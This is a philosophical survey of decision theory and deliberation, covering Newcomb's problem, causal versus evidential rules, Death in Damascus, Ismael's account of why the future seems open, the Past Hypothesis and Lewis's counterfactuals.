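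A predictor might scan the woman's brain and follow her reasoning but be unable to forecast a coin toss. If a coin decides, and he predicts one box half the time, people assigned to one box average $500,000 and people assigned to two average $501,000. By this test the scanner case is like the gene case, and Price says that with fairly realistic predictors she should take both boxes.

Price and Liu (2018), in *“Click!” Bait for Causalists*, use another test, in which an evidentialist asks whether people who follow her policy would get richer in the long run. If both sides agree that they would, she takes one box and claims that her choice affects what is in the other box. With the brain scanner, people who reason their way to one box average $990,000, so she would take one box. The two tests therefore give different answers for the brain scanner, which seems the easiest predictor to believe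 in.

Random assignment is the better test for an agency theorist. On the long-run test, giving up smoking would count as a cause of not having the overwhelming gene, because people who gave up for the evidentialist's reason would not have it. Random assignment avoids this result, as long as people can be kept to the option they draw. It also closely matches the 1993 definition's supposition that nothing earlier led to the act. An agency theorist should therefore take both boxes when the forecast rests on causes of her choice, and one box when the predictor is a seer.

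Price argues that a woman who isn't choosing at random is still entitled to reason as though she were, because she can't regard her act as correlated with anything she could find out before she decides. Once she found it out, she could break the correlation. If someone told her that the scanner had forecast one box, for example, she could take two. This seems right for the scanner, but someone could also look into a box that a seer had filled and tell her what was there. Price admits that if both boxes were transparent, it would be unclear whether she could believe the story and still think she had a choice.

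### The two-boxer's reply

Two-boxers agree that one-boxers end up richer, but reply that the predictor rewards irrational people and that each winner would have had another $1,000 if she had taken both boxes. Kment's *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* sets out a related argument. The woman would take both boxes if she knew whether the opaque box was full or empty, whichever it was. She can therefore follow the advice of her better-informed self without having the information.

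Price and Liu deny that the two-boxer is entitled to the claim about what each winner would have had. They borrow a case from Dummett, in which a man finds that his envelopes never contain bills if he says "Click!" before opening them. After months of this, and after looking for an ordinary explanation and finding none, he has good reason to say it. In Price and Liu's version, saying it costs tuppence. A two-boxer will tell him that the envelope's contents are already fixed, so he is wasting his money. He can reply that if he hadn't said "Click!", somebody would have sent him a bill.

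Price and Liu think the two-boxer then faces a dilemma. If she settles what causes what by a rule unconnected with choice, such as that causes never come after their effects, she has to explain why a rational person should always follow that rule when acting. If she instead says that causes are whatever it is rational to use as means, she can't appeal to causation to settle which choice is rational.

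A causalist can accept the first of these burdens. Gallow, in *Decision and Foreknowledge*, holds that an act is worth choosing only for what it would bring about, and gives a persuasive example. A woman chooses between two boxes, Lefty and Righty, which have the same contents. Each holds $100 if a perfectly accurate predictor expected her to choose Lefty, and $10 if he expected her to choose Righty. On the evidential rule, Lefty is worth $100 and Righty $10, so she should be willing to pay up to $90 for Lefty. A friend who could see inside the boxes would think she was wasting that money, whether each held $100 or $10.

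Gallow says that the chooser controls what she should believe about the boxes and mistakes this for control over what is in them. This is a better argument than the appeal to the missing $1,000, because we can see that the boxes are alike without first deciding whether one-boxers are rational. It doesn't refute Price, who would say that the chooser does control the contents when the predictor is a seer, but it makes that claim harder to defend. If the predictor is a brain scanner, an agency theorist who uses random assignment can agree with Gallow.

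### Bets on the past

Ahmed recommends one box without redefining causation. Weirich (2015), in a review of *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, reports that Ahmed prefers the evidential rule partly because it is simpler, since an agent can apply it without information about causes. Ahmed and Price can both recommend one box, but Ahmed rejects Ramsey's thesis that a deliberator must treat her act as irrelevant to the past. He thinks she may learn about the past from her choice, as anyone else may.

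In one of Ahmed's cases, as Kment tells it, a woman is certain that the past and the laws of nature determine everything she does. She can raise her arm or keep it down. Let P be the proposition that yesterday's state of the universe, together with the laws, guarantees that she keeps it down. Raising it wins $10 if P is true and loses $1 if P is false. Keeping it down wins $1 if P is true and loses $10 if P is false. Raising her arm is better by $9 either way, so a causal decision theorist recommends it. But if she raises it, P is false and she is sure to lose $1, whereas if she keeps it down, P is true and she is sure to win $1.

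Kment agrees with Ahmed that the agent should keep her arm down, though he rejects the evidential rule as a general guide. He thinks an agent should apply that rule assuming that facts beyond her influence determine her act, apply the causal rule assuming that they don't, and average the results, weighting each by how likely she thinks its assumption is. Weirich describes a less compromising reply, which is that a woman who raises her arm and loses a dollar would have lost ten by keeping it down.

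The 1993 definition leads to a poor choice here. If the woman supposes that her act has no prior causes, she supposes that P, the proposition she is betting on, is false, so she raises her arm to lose one dollar rather than ten. Price's later proposal does better, because even if a coin toss settled her choice, she would think that the past had determined how the coin landed. The correlation would remain, and she would keep her arm down. But Price would then have to say that she affects what yesterday was like, a claim Ahmed doesn't need to make.

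Ahmed also argues that causalists can't consistently rely on the thought that a one-boxer could have done better. Suppose the clear box is empty, and the opaque box holds $100 if and only if the predictor predicted that the agent would take one box. Before opening it, the agent must bet on whether the prediction was right. A bet that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, and a bet that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25. A causalist has no reason to prefer one box, so she may take both, and she will then bet that the reliable predictor was right. Whatever the prediction was, she ends up with $25, but she would have ended up with $75 if she had taken one box and bet that the predictor was wrong.

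Weirich answers that the agent directly controls only the choice in front of her, so she should judge each choice separately and not the pair. This reply is consistent, but it weakens the two-boxer's complaint, which now applies only to a person who could have done better by a single choice.

### An appointment with Death

Lewis needed an act credence to bet on tails, and the need is more pressing in some other decisions. In Death in Damascus, a problem that Allan Gibbard and William Harper took from an old story, Death tells a man that he will come for him tomorrow. The man can stay in Damascus or travel to Aleppo. Death will go to the city listed in his appointment book, which is based on a forecast, made weeks ago and 99% reliable, of where the man would be. Suppose the man values surviving at 10 and dying at 0, and travelling subtracts 1.

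| | Death is in Damascus | Death is in Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stays in Damascus | 0 | 10 |
| Goes to Aleppo | 9 | −1 |

If his credence that Death will be in Aleppo is q, staying is worth 10q to a causal decision theorist and going is worth 9 − 10q. He can't compare them without a value for q, and his best evidence about where Death will be is where he is likely to go. If his credence that he will go to Aleppo is p, then q is 0.99p + 0.01(1 − p), or 0.01 + 0.98p.

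Suppose he begins by thinking he will probably stay, with p at 0.1. Staying is worth about 1.1 and going about 7.9, so he leans towards Aleppo. But if p rises to 0.9, staying is worth about 8.9 and going about 0.1, and he wishes he were staying. If he keeps adjusting his credences in small enough steps, as in Skyrms's model of deliberation, he settles where the options are equally good, at 4.5 each, with q at 0.45 and p at about 0.449.

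Joyce thinks a rational agent should reach such a balance before acting, because until then he hasn't used all his evidence about what his acts would bring about. Once he does, he may pick either city. The man's act credence gives him information about where Death is, but it doesn't give him a reason to go anywhere in particular, so Joyce can still call it a fallacy to reason from "I am likely to" to "I should". A person with no act credences would have to find this information elsewhere or do without it, and a causal decision theorist who denied him act credences could hardly advise him.

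An evidentialist doesn't need act credences. Given that the man stays, he is almost certain to meet Death in Damascus, so staying is worth 0.1 and going is worth −0.9. He should stay and save himself the journey. The case for act credences therefore applies only to people who already accept causal decision theory.

Ahmed has used a version of the story to argue that they shouldn't. Suppose the man can pay 1 to let a coin choose his city, and whoever wrote the appointment book can't predict the coin. Whatever q is, the average of 10q and 9 − 10q is 4.5, so the toss is worth 3.5 after the fee. For a causal decision theorist, one of the cities is always worth at least 4.5, so the man should never pay. But men who pay survive about half the time, and men who don't pay nearly always die. An evidentialist compares 3.5 with 0.1 and pays. Here the balance that Skyrms and Joyce describe seems to reflect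 the man's predicament more than it solves it.

### Deciding by intervention

Interventionist decision theory offers a way to keep act credences and ignore what an act would reveal about its causes. Christopher Meek and Clark Glymour suggested in 1994 that a person who follows the causal rule is calculating expected value in the ordinary way but regards her choice as an intervention. Christopher Hitchcock and Stern have developed the idea. The value of an act A is

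the sum over outcomes O of P(O | do(A)) × (the value of O)

where do(A) sets the act from outside, as in the doctor's trial.

Suppose the woman has a credence of 0.6 that she will take one box. Her credence that the opaque box is full is then 0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.01, or 0.598. If she learned that she had taken one box, it would rise to 0.99. Setting her choice with the do-operator cuts its link with whatever the predictor relied on, so her credence that the box is full stays at 0.598. Taking one box therefore has an expected value of $598,000, and taking both has an expected value of $599,000. She uses her act credence to estimate what the predictor did, then compares her options without treating either as further evidence of the prediction.

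This confirms that a deliberator can set the evidence aside without the crowding-out thesis. But an agency theorist can't use the calculation to explain where causes come from, because it starts from a causal diagram. If the predictor is a seer, Price would draw an arrow from the choice to the forecast, and the same formula would recommend taking one box.

Interventionists sometimes disagree with orthodox causal decision theorists too. Gallow says the theories of Hitchcock and Stern do so only when an agent has foreknowledge, meaning knowledge of the future that future events have caused. In one of his examples, Santa has left one gift for a woman and one for her sister. One gift contains a toy and the other contains coal. The woman has a sticker to put on either gift, and an oracle tells her that the gift with the sticker will turn out to contain the toy. The sticker doesn't affect what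 is inside, so an orthodox causalist says it doesn't matter where she puts it.

An interventionist can set the act first and then update on the oracle's report. Before the oracle spoke, the woman's own gift was as likely to contain the toy as her sister's. With an oracle that is right 99% of the time, the report makes it 99% likely that she has the toy if she puts the sticker on her own gift, and 1% likely if she puts it on her sister's, so she should put it on her own.

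Gallow thinks this advice repeats the mistake about Lefty and Righty. He reports that Roberts, who devised decisions of this kind, accepts the advice and infers that the sticker would cause Santa to have given her the toy. An agency theorist seems bound to make the same inference, since on the agency theory an effective means is a cause. An interventionist can recommend the sticker as a good strategy without calling it a cause of anything Santa did, because her diagram has no arrow from the sticker to Santa.

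## Why does the future look open to someone who is deciding?

A two-boxer in Newcomb's problem tells herself that the opaque box is already full or empty, but she doesn't think of her choice as already made. Most people regard the past as fixed and the future as open, and someone who is deciding can hardly avoid doing so, because she has to think of each of her options as something she might do.

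Physics gives this attitude little obvious support. Relativity treats space and time as a single four-dimensional whole and doesn't pick out one moment as the present for the entire universe. Many philosophers infer that all times are equally real, just as all places are. They then have to explain why the future seems unsettled when distant places don't.

### Beliefs that make themselves true

In "Decision and the Open Future" (2012), the philosopher Jenann Ismael traces the future's apparent openness to the way people experience their own wills. According to Sullivan's *The Future of the Philosophy of Time* (2012), a review of the book that contains the paper, Ismael's explanation is that a person discovers that some of what happens depends on her will, and she can't observe her will passively, as she might watch the weather.

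The argument rests on a claim about belief, which *Varieties of Epistemic Freedom* (Fernandes 2016) explains using the example of Tamsin, who is wondering whether to go to bed or stay up reading. On Ismael's account, Tamsin's decision to go to bed is the belief that she decides to go to bed. This belief can't be false, because having the belief is making the decision. Ismael compares it to saying "I promise", which makes a promise rather than reporting one.

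Most beliefs have to fit the evidence a person already has. If Tamsin wants to know whether her sister is asleep, she should consider the time and whether the light is on. But suppose Tamsin has stayed up on nine of the last ten nights. If she now decides to go to bed, that record doesn't prove her wrong about what she has decided. Ismael wrote that in such a case "evidence is irrelevant because I cannot be wrong".

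David Velleman had described a similar freedom in the 1980s and called it epistemic freedom. A person has it when she could affirm any of several incompatible things and be right whichever she affirmed. Velleman also identifies decisions with beliefs, but he means beliefs about acts, and he thinks these beliefs help to cause the acts. He thinks Tamsin has a standing desire to know what she is doing as she starts to do it. If sleep and her book attract her about equally, coming to believe that she will stay up gives her a further motive to stay up, which may be enough to make her do it. The same is true of believing that she will go to bed. So she is entitled to form either belief, even if the rest of her evidence proves that she will stay up. She would lose this freedom if she learned that someone had glued her to the armchair, because believing that she was going to bed would no longer lead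 her to go. Velleman concludes that people mistake their licence to say that they will do any of several things for a real possibility of doing any of them.

Fernandes objects that these accounts also make people free over beliefs they form in the ordinary way. For example, a nervous speaker might know that she will speak well if she expects to and badly if she doesn't. Either expectation would come true, so she seems to have epistemic freedom. But she forms her expectation by remembering how her earlier talks went, and she doesn't feel that she is choosing how well she will speak.

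Fernandes also thinks the accounts are wrong about when such a belief becomes justified. Once Tamsin has decided to go to bed, she has excellent grounds for believing that she has. Before then, her only evidence is a record of nine late nights out of ten. She knows that either belief would be true if she formed it, but this gives her no reason to form one rather than the other. The accounts therefore seem to require that she can adopt whichever belief she likes. A theorist who assumes this could just as well have assumed from the start that she can decide as she likes.

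A more modest point survives these objections and doesn't require decisions to be beliefs. If Tamsin decides contrary to her record, she hasn't made a mistake about herself, because the record was evidence of what she would decide and her actual decision supersedes it.

### The computer's next answer

In *The Open Universe*, Ismael starts instead with what happens when something tries to describe a world that contains it. She imagines a computer that stores every known fact. Someone asks it whether the next answer on its screen will be "no". If it displays "yes", it is wrong, because the answer on the screen isn't "no". If it displays "no", it is also wrong, because the answer is "no".

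A second computer could answer the question correctly, and so could the first one a minute later. So the question is legitimate and concerns a physical fact, but more information wouldn't help the first computer answer it. Its builders can't easily confine the problem to questions about the screen, because if somebody reads the screen and tells a friend what appeared, the computer will have the same trouble with questions about what the friend will hear.

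Ismael calls this interference because giving the answer changes the fact it describes. In *Author Response to Commentaries*, Ismael (2024) distinguishes it from two more familiar obstacles to knowledge. A wall may stop someone from seeing what is behind it. Or she may let air out of a tyre while attaching a gauge, and so change the pressure she is trying to measure. In both cases there was a fact that she failed to learn. The computer's difficulty is different because the word that will appear depends on its answer.

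Interference can also make an answer true. If someone asks the computer whether its next answer will be "yes", it will be right whether it displays "yes" or "no". An influential analyst can push up a share price by forecasting that it will rise.

Ismael thinks a person's forecasts of her own conduct are subject to interference too. She describes a woman who goes back and forth all night over a big decision and settles on the cautious course. When the woman's partner says he knew she would, she angrily does the opposite. Any forecast that reaches her can become a reason to do something else. Ismael concludes that an agent can't "stabilise" the future as an object of knowledge, meaning that she can't settle what will happen independently of what she goes on to think about it.

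Someone can hear a forecast of her own decision and believe it without paradox. The woman in Hieronymi's example, who knows that she will adopt a child, believes her friend's forecast that she will. Ismael accepts in her response that people can predict themselves "in all kinds of ways", and that paradox isn't essential to her view. Her view requires only that the forecast depend on the decision. The friend will be right if the woman decides to adopt, but the woman could still make her wrong. So the question about "yes" is a better model of most decisions than the question about "no".

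### Pippa and Hong Kong

Braddon-Mitchell and Miller (2023), in *On Explaining Temporally Asymmetric Experiences*, doubt that interference explains as much as Ismael hopes. They agree that a machine can't predict itself in complete detail. It would need a model of itself, but the model would add new parts that also need modeling, and so on without end. But people don't need complete detail to have a good idea of what they will do.

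In their example, Pippa works in Michigan and is considering a job in Hong Kong. She has gathered a lot of information about both jobs. During a tea break, she wonders why she is bothering, since she knows what she is like and is almost certain to stay. Then she goes back to deliberating and eventually decides to stay. Her friend Janet had predicted this on the same grounds.

Braddon-Mitchell and Miller suggest that one part of Pippa's mind was deliberating while another was forecasting, and that the forecast did not affect the deliberation. Only the deliberating part was unable to predict its result without reaching it. If that is right, it is parts of minds, rather than whole people, that take a "deliberative stance". Hieronymi, who also rejects talk of standpoints, traces the metaphor to Kant. Pippa can see her deliberation as a process with a foreseeable outcome, so Braddon-Mitchell and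 Miller don't find it obvious why her future should feel open.

Ismael replies that being predictable doesn't make a person's future less open. Her husband can predict what she will order in a restaurant, and the choice is still hers. What matters is that a person who hears a forecast about herself can act against it. If Janet predicts that Pippa will stay and tells her so, Pippa can still take the job in Hong Kong, and Janet will have been wrong. Janet can avoid that risk only by keeping the forecast to herself. In this sense the forecast has to fit the decision, not the other way round.

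This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that Pippa's forecast closes off her future. But Braddon-Mitchell and Miller also asked the psychological question of why the future feels as it does, and Pippa's power to defy a forecast may or may not be the source of that feeling. They propose to test whether people who can view their own deliberations dispassionately also report a different experience of time, an idea Ismael likes. Ismael's account describes a real difference between deciding and observing, but until someone runs the test, we can only guess whether people feel that difference as openness.

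### What a decision has to settle

In *A Deliberative Account of Causation*, Fernandes (2016) also explains apparent freedom by a deliberator's beliefs, but she thinks it matters what those beliefs leave out. She sets two conditions on deliberation. Tamsin's beliefs must not settle what she will decide, but her decision, once made, must settle what she will do by giving her adequate grounds for believing that she will do it. Bed and book then look like alternatives, and her decision seems to select one.

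The first condition is close to Levi's requirement that an option be a serious possibility, but it doesn't imply the crowding-out thesis. Tamsin may think it 90% likely that she will stay up, and even make plans on that basis, as long as she isn't certain. Price treated Velleman's, Joyce's and Levi's views as different ways of expressing one idea, but Fernandes points out that they conflict when someone *is* certain. For Velleman, a person with conclusive evidence of what she will do can still be free to decide otherwise, whereas on the view Fernandes prefers, she will no longer seem free to herself.

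Hieronymi's example seems to favour Velleman, because the woman is certain she will adopt but still deliberates. Fernandes could say that the woman is not really certain as long as the reasons against adopting might still persuade her. This is probably true of many people who say they know what they will decide, but it is hard to see why it must be true of all of them.

The second condition looks more secure, and it has a surprising consequence for Vavova's runner, who has kept only 30% of her past exercise resolutions. If she decides to run a marathon next year, her decision gives her poor grounds for believing she will run it. On Fernandes's model, she can deliberate about whether to enter the race or whether to train this evening, but not, strictly speaking, about whether to run. Ismael notices the same gap between deciding and acting in people who decide to stop gambling and then go on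 gambling. The distant future is uncertain for such people, but it isn't open in the way Tamsin's bedtime is, because their decisions don't settle it.

### The Past Hypothesis

Interference has no direction in time of its own. A fact might depend on an answer whether the fact comes before or after it, so nothing yet rules out a past that depends on what Tamsin decides tonight. Ismael gets the direction from thermodynamics, using what the philosopher David Albert calls the Past Hypothesis, the assumption that the universe had very low entropy in the distant past.

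The entropy of a system is proportional to the logarithm of the number of microscopic arrangements that would look the same on a large scale. If a box contains ten molecules, there is only one way for all ten to be in the left half, but 252 ways for five to be in each half. If every arrangement is equally likely, ten molecules that start on the left will very probably spread out. Cream disperses in coffee for the same reason, with vastly more molecules.

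Newton's laws work equally well in both directions of time. Given a half-melted ice cube in warm water, the laws and the assumption about equally likely arrangements correctly predict that the ice will go on melting. But the same calculation run backwards wrongly implies that the ice was probably smaller a few minutes ago and has been growing. The Past Hypothesis, the assumption that the world started in a highly ordered state, rules out such histories. Once it is added, the calculation implies that the ice cube was most likely bigger.

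An ordered past also fills the present with records. Tracks in the snow show which way a skier went, but nothing on an untouched slope shows which way the next skier will go. Braddon-Mitchell and Miller object that the past and future differ here only in degree. People do know some things about the future, and a creature could in principle seem to remember a little of its future and a lot of its past. They think self-prediction adds only another difference of degree, since people can roughly predict what they will do and roughly reconstruct what they did, with records making the reconstruction easier. But they grant that a person can act contrary to a forecast, whereas she can't change what a record shows she did. Pippa can't change what she had for breakfast yesterday when someone reminds her of it.

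Pippa can't do anything about the next eclipse either. Ismael accepts this, and says that interference affects many future events but not all of them. So if openness comes from interference, the future eclipse is no more open to her than the breakfast she has already eaten. The account explains why the part of the future that people deliberate about seems open, but not why the whole future should.

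Ismael explains why people can affect the future by asking what an agent should expect if she acts in a certain way. If she walks across a beach, she should expect footprints, and if she drops ice into a glass of water, she should expect the water to cool. These effects are records of her act, so they lie in the future for the same reason that we can learn about the past from records. An intelligent agent chooses her acts for the records they will leave. Ismael points out that her argument doesn't assume that causation has a direction or use counterfactuals. This matters to an agency theorist, who can't explain causation in terms of deliberation if deliberation already depends on a difference between causes and effects.

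Another commentator, Zijian Zhu, objects that a person's beliefs about something can waver even when the thing itself is settled, and that if wavering did unsettle things, it would unsettle the past too. Ismael answers with two cases. A detective suspects a burglar, then the husband, then the butler. A patient is choosing between a lifetime of medicine and a risky operation that might cure her. Both keep changing their minds, but the detective's wavering makes no difference to who committed the crime, whereas whether the patient has the operation depends on how her wavering ends.

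Ismael thinks that records account for this difference. Let E be some past event, and let A and B be two things that an agent could do now. If the present contains a record of E, then

P(E | present records, Past Hypothesis, A) = P(E | present records, Past Hypothesis, B)

Her act makes no difference to the probability of E once the calculation includes the record. This holds even if nobody has found the record, as long as some physically possible process could reveal it. Ismael calls this a sketch and says it is still an open question whether records protect the past completely or only for practical purposes.

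### Which way an agent faces

Price finds two gaps in Ismael's account. He illustrates the first with the angels from Wim Wenders's film *Wings of Desire*, who watch over the people of Berlin. In Price's version, an angel sits on each Berliner's shoulder and tries to predict what she will do. The angels have no desires and take no actions, but their predictions unsettle some Berliners in ways the angels can't foresee, and these reactions make some of the predictions false. The angels therefore encounter interference, but they have no sense of controlling the future. Price then imagines a mind related to its own body in this way, and suggests that people who have been severely depressed may know roughly what that is like.

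Ismael agrees that interference doesn't turn an observer into a deliberator, so the disagreement here is mostly about the word "agent". She uses it for anything that does something, including a rock rolling downhill, and builds up to deliberation in stages.

Price's second complaint is that Ismael hasn't explained why people *can't* affect the past. Given the physics, an act can be evidence about the past as well as the future. In Berlin, choosing a jam doughnut is evidence of a childhood in the city as well as of sugar on the fingers afterwards. Why, then, shouldn't the woman in Berlin choose jam in order to have grown up there?

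Ismael's equation gives only part of an answer. Suppose the city's old school registers show where the woman grew up. Given what they show, her choice of doughnut provides no further evidence about her childhood. But she hasn't seen the registers. Her credence that she grew up in Berlin is 0.5, and it would be about 0.67 given that she chooses jam. She could reason that choosing jam won't alter the registers, whatever they show, and so keep her credence at 0.5. But then she is weighting the two possible registers by their unconditional probabilities instead of their probabilities given her choice. Nothing in thermodynamics requires this weighting, and causal and evidential decision theorists disagree about whether to use it. Ismael has explained why the woman can look up where she grew up but can't decide it. Ramsey's claim that her choice is irrelevant to it *for her* needs a further argument.

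Price's argument appeals to the agent's orientation in time. The woman deliberates before she acts, so the reasoning that would break the link between her childhood and her choice comes between them. She does not deliberate between the choice and the sugar, so that link remains. On this view, people use "the past" to mean the side of the act on which they deliberate.

Ismael explains an agent's orientation in time by starting from the Past Hypothesis. Any creature that gathers information and acts on it has to take in energy and give off heat, so it depends on the same rise in entropy that leaves records. Natural selection then favoured creatures that could use records. Ismael thinks it is misleading to treat the agent's orientation as a separate ingredient that she brings from outside.

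These positions are compatible, and Fernandes combines them. She follows Price in saying that people can't decide for the sake of the past because deliberation comes before decision and undermines the evidence. She then explains why deliberation comes first by appealing to the difference between what people know about the past and what they know about the future. Statistical mechanics can explain this difference without mentioning causes, so her argument keeps Price's step but gives it the physical basis Ismael wants. Fernandes adds that physics alone wouldn't explain why anyone should care about the relations it picks out as causal. They matter because people need them when deciding on one thing in order to achieve another.

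### Openness without indeterminism

Philosophers also use "open" in two stronger senses. The future is open in the first sense if the laws of nature and the present state of the world allow more than one continuation, which is indeterminism. It is open in the second if there is no fact yet about what will happen. Barnes and Cameron's *Back to the Open Future* defends a version of the second, on which it is metaphysically indeterminate how things will turn out.

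Velleman, Ismael and Fernandes are not explaining openness in either of these senses. The physicist Carlo Rovelli describes a strictly deterministic chess computer that explores many ways a game could go before it chooses a move. He says that the future is literally open for this computer, because the range of possible games helps determine which one happens. Conversely, if an atom's decay tonight is a matter of pure chance, its future is open in the indeterminist's sense, but nobody is deciding it. Gallow, writing on causal decision theory, assumes that facts about the future are as fixed and determinate as facts about the past, and he can still ask what a person should do.

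The three writers differ on whether the appearance of openness is an illusion. Velleman thinks the feeling that several futures are really possible is mistaken, even if we are genuinely free to affirm any of them. Fernandes thinks her kind of account could either explain away an illusion of freedom or explain what freedom is in a deterministic world. Ismael insists that the openness is not an illusion and is more than a lack of knowledge.

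One of her arguments for this draws on relativity. She develops it in a separate paper, summarised on her page *Determinism, Free Will*. Nothing travels faster than light, so the events that could have affected a person by now don't include everything that will affect them later. Even if the laws are deterministic, then, a person's own past doesn't determine their future. Braddon-Mitchell and Miller illustrate this with a Larry Niven story in which the core of the galaxy has exploded and deadly radiation is heading for Earth. The sky looks normal, because light from the explosion can't arrive before the radiation does. They object, however, that people could never have collected and processed all the information needed to predict their future anyway, so learning that the task is impossible in principle doesn't help to explain how the future feels.

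Ismael replies that she was only trying to block the argument that openness must be ignorance because the past and the laws have already fixed the future. Relativity does block that argument in its simplest form. But it makes the arrival of the radiation open in the same way as Tamsin's bedtime, so it can't explain what is special about deciding. Ismael also admits that, seen from the end of Tamsin's life, events from long before her birth would be enough to fix everything she did. Ismael finds this puzzling, but denies that it makes Tamsin's acts "already" settled while Tamsin was deliberating.

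Ismael's better argument is the one about interference. Unlike the detective, the patient who is choosing whether to have an operation isn't missing information that somebody could give her, so "ignorance" is the wrong word for her situation. But Ismael also writes that the universe is incomplete for the people in it, and that the world comes into being as they experience it. The patient's case doesn't support this if it means that there is no fact about what she will do. She can consistently believe that one of the two outcomes will happen, as Gallow would, and that which one depends on her.

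## Which conditional statements does a deliberator rely on?

A patient choosing whether to have an operation can ask what will happen if she has it, or what would happen if she had it. Philosophers call an answer to the first question an indicative conditional and an answer to the second a counterfactual, often even when she may still have the operation. The two usually agree, but not always. Everyone who knows that somebody shot Kennedy should accept that if Oswald didn't do it, someone else did. But to accept that if Oswald hadn't done it, someone else would have, they would have to believe in something like a second gunman.

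Ramsey described how people judge indicative conditionals in a passage that Krzyżanowska (2018) quotes in *Deliberationally Useless Conditionals*. To judge whether B will happen if A does, a person hypothetically adds A to what she already knows and decides how strongly to believe B on that basis. Some philosophers conclude that her credence in the indicative should equal P(B | A), the conditional probability that evidential decision theory uses. Causal decision theorists have preferred counterfactuals. In 1978 Gibbard and Harper wrote that a person weighing a major decision should ask, for each act, what would happen if she performed it.

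### The seminary and the army

Keith DeRose imagined Sophie, who is choosing between a seminary and the army. Choosing the seminary would be strong evidence that she has a genetic condition that will almost certainly kill her before she is 40, though neither career affects her health. Suppose that 10 in every 100 people who face this choice have the condition, and that 9 of those 10 choose the seminary, along with 1 of the other 90. Suppose also that everyone with the condition dies before 40 and nobody else does. Then 9 of the 10 people who choose the seminary die before 40, compared with 1 of the 90 who join the army.

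| | Credence that she will die young if she chooses it | Credence that she would die young if she chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Seminary | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Army | about 0.01 | 0.1 |

If Sophie relied on the indicatives, she would join the army to avoid an early death, but if she relied on the counterfactuals, she would see that her risk is the same either way and choose the career she prefers. DeRose thinks most people can sense that her wish not to die young is no good reason to avoid the seminary, because she already either has the condition or lacks it.

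But the second column depends on a particular reading of the counterfactuals. *DeRose on the Conditionals of Deliberation* discusses an example of Lewis's in which Jim and Jack quarrelled yesterday and Jack is still furious. It seems that if Jim asked Jack for help today, Jack would refuse. But Jim is proud and would never ask after such a quarrel. So if he asked, there would have to have been no quarrel, and Jack would help him after all. Philosophers call this reasoning backtracking because it goes from an act back to its causes and then forward again.

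This is a reasonable remark about what Jim's asking would reveal, but bad advice for Jim. If he acts on it, he will ask a man who is still furious. Jack is generous in the imagined case only because the quarrel never happened, and Jim can't undo the quarrel. If Sophie backtracks, she compares the prospects of a woman who probably has the condition with those of a woman who almost certainly doesn't, and gets 0.9 and 0.01 again. Changing "will" to "would" doesn't help her unless she also keeps the past the same in both cases.

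### Lewis's small miracle

Lewis (1979), in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*, observed that if he had been typing different words that day, different words would have been on the page the next day. He doubted that anyone could say anything clearly true about how the day before would have been different. His theory uses possible worlds, meaning complete ways that things could have been. Roughly, "if A happened, B would happen" is true if B happens in the worlds most like ours in which A happens. Lewis ranked what makes a world like ours:

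1. It has no large, widespread violations of our laws of nature.
2. It matches our world exactly over as much of space and time as possible.
3. It has no small, local violations of our laws either.
4. Approximate similarity counts for little or nothing.

Suppose that Sophie is going to join the army and that our laws are deterministic. For her to choose the seminary after exactly the same past, something must break those laws. One extra neuron firing in her brain just before she decides would be enough, and Lewis called such an event a small miracle. A world where this happens matches ours until the miracle, including her genes, and obeys our laws afterwards. A world without the miracle would need a different past all the way back, and Lewis ranked an exact match with our past above avoiding a small miracle. So if Sophie lacks the condition, she would still lack it if she chose the seminary.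 The miracle works like the do-operator, since it cuts the link between her choice and whatever would normally explain it.

The future isn't fixed in the same way, because her choice would leave many traces, such as letters and memories. Only a large miracle could remove them all and bring later history back into line with ours. Lewis tried to derive the fixed past in this way rather than lay it down as a rule, partly to leave room for time travel and backward causation.

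But the derivation has a gap. Suppose a cook fried an egg this morning. If we alter a few molecules in the state of the world at noon and apply Newton's laws backwards, we get a world that matches ours exactly after noon but has a very different morning, in which nobody fried the egg. This also takes only a small miracle, so by Lewis's ranking this world seems as close to ours as one in which the cook changed their mind. The Past Hypothesis would exclude the strange morning, as it excluded the growing ice cube. Albert treats the Past Hypothesis as a law of physics and holds it fixed when he evaluates counterfactuals. Loew (2017), in *The Asymmetry of Counterfactual Dependence*, calls his account the most influential explanation of why counterfactuals have a direction in time.

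### What the agent has evidence of

Fernandes objects instead that Lewis never explains why his ranking should matter to anybody. Even if the ranking gives the right answers, Sophie could ask why she should care what happens in worlds with small miracles.

Fernandes proposes to hold fixed whatever the agent's evidence settles independently of her decision, and then ask what her decision would be evidence for. Fernandes counts something as evidence if the agent has access to it now and it is reliably correlated with something else, whether or not the agent knows about the correlation. For example, someone who sees storm clouds has evidence of rain even if she knows nothing about the weather.

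If Tamsin sees those clouds and is deciding whether to take an umbrella, the two methods agree that she would stay dry if she took it and get wet if she didn't. Lewis would keep the clouds, change Tamsin's decision with a small miracle and let the laws produce the rain. Fernandes would hold the rain fixed, although it is in the future, because the clouds determine it whatever Tamsin decides.

Sophie's case is harder for Fernandes. If nobody has tested her genes, her evidence doesn't settle whether she has the condition, so the first step doesn't hold it fixed. Her choice would be excellent evidence about the condition, so the second step seems to bring back the 0.9. Fernandes needs to add, as she does elsewhere, that choosing a career for the sake of one's genes would undermine the usual correlation. This is Price's argument about motives, which works for many genes but failed for the gene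 that overwhelmed every other desire. Lewis's small miracle doesn't change Sophie's genes in any version of the story.

Time travel cases support Fernandes's view. Lewis's character Tim goes back in time to shoot his grandfather as a young man. In Fernandes's variant, Tim's target is young Maurice, his grandfather's future business partner. Maurice's death wouldn't prevent Tim from being born, so the story has no paradox of that kind. Suppose Tim has a photograph in his pocket of Maurice at seventy.

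If Tim holds the past fixed and lets the future vary, he will conclude that if he fired, Maurice would die, since the gun is loaded and the range is short. On Fernandes's method, he should instead hold Maurice's survival fixed, because the photograph establishes it, and conclude that if he fired, Maurice would live, perhaps because the bullet missed. Tim would do better to rely on this second counterfactual, since the first would encourage him to try to kill Maurice when he has every reason to think he will fail.

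It is less clear that Lewis's full theory gives the first answer. The photograph was in Tim's pocket before he took aim, so it is part of the past that the other world should match. But if Maurice dies young in that world, nobody could have photographed him as an old man, and it might take a large miracle to put the photograph in Tim's pocket. A world in which Tim misses could therefore be closer to ours.

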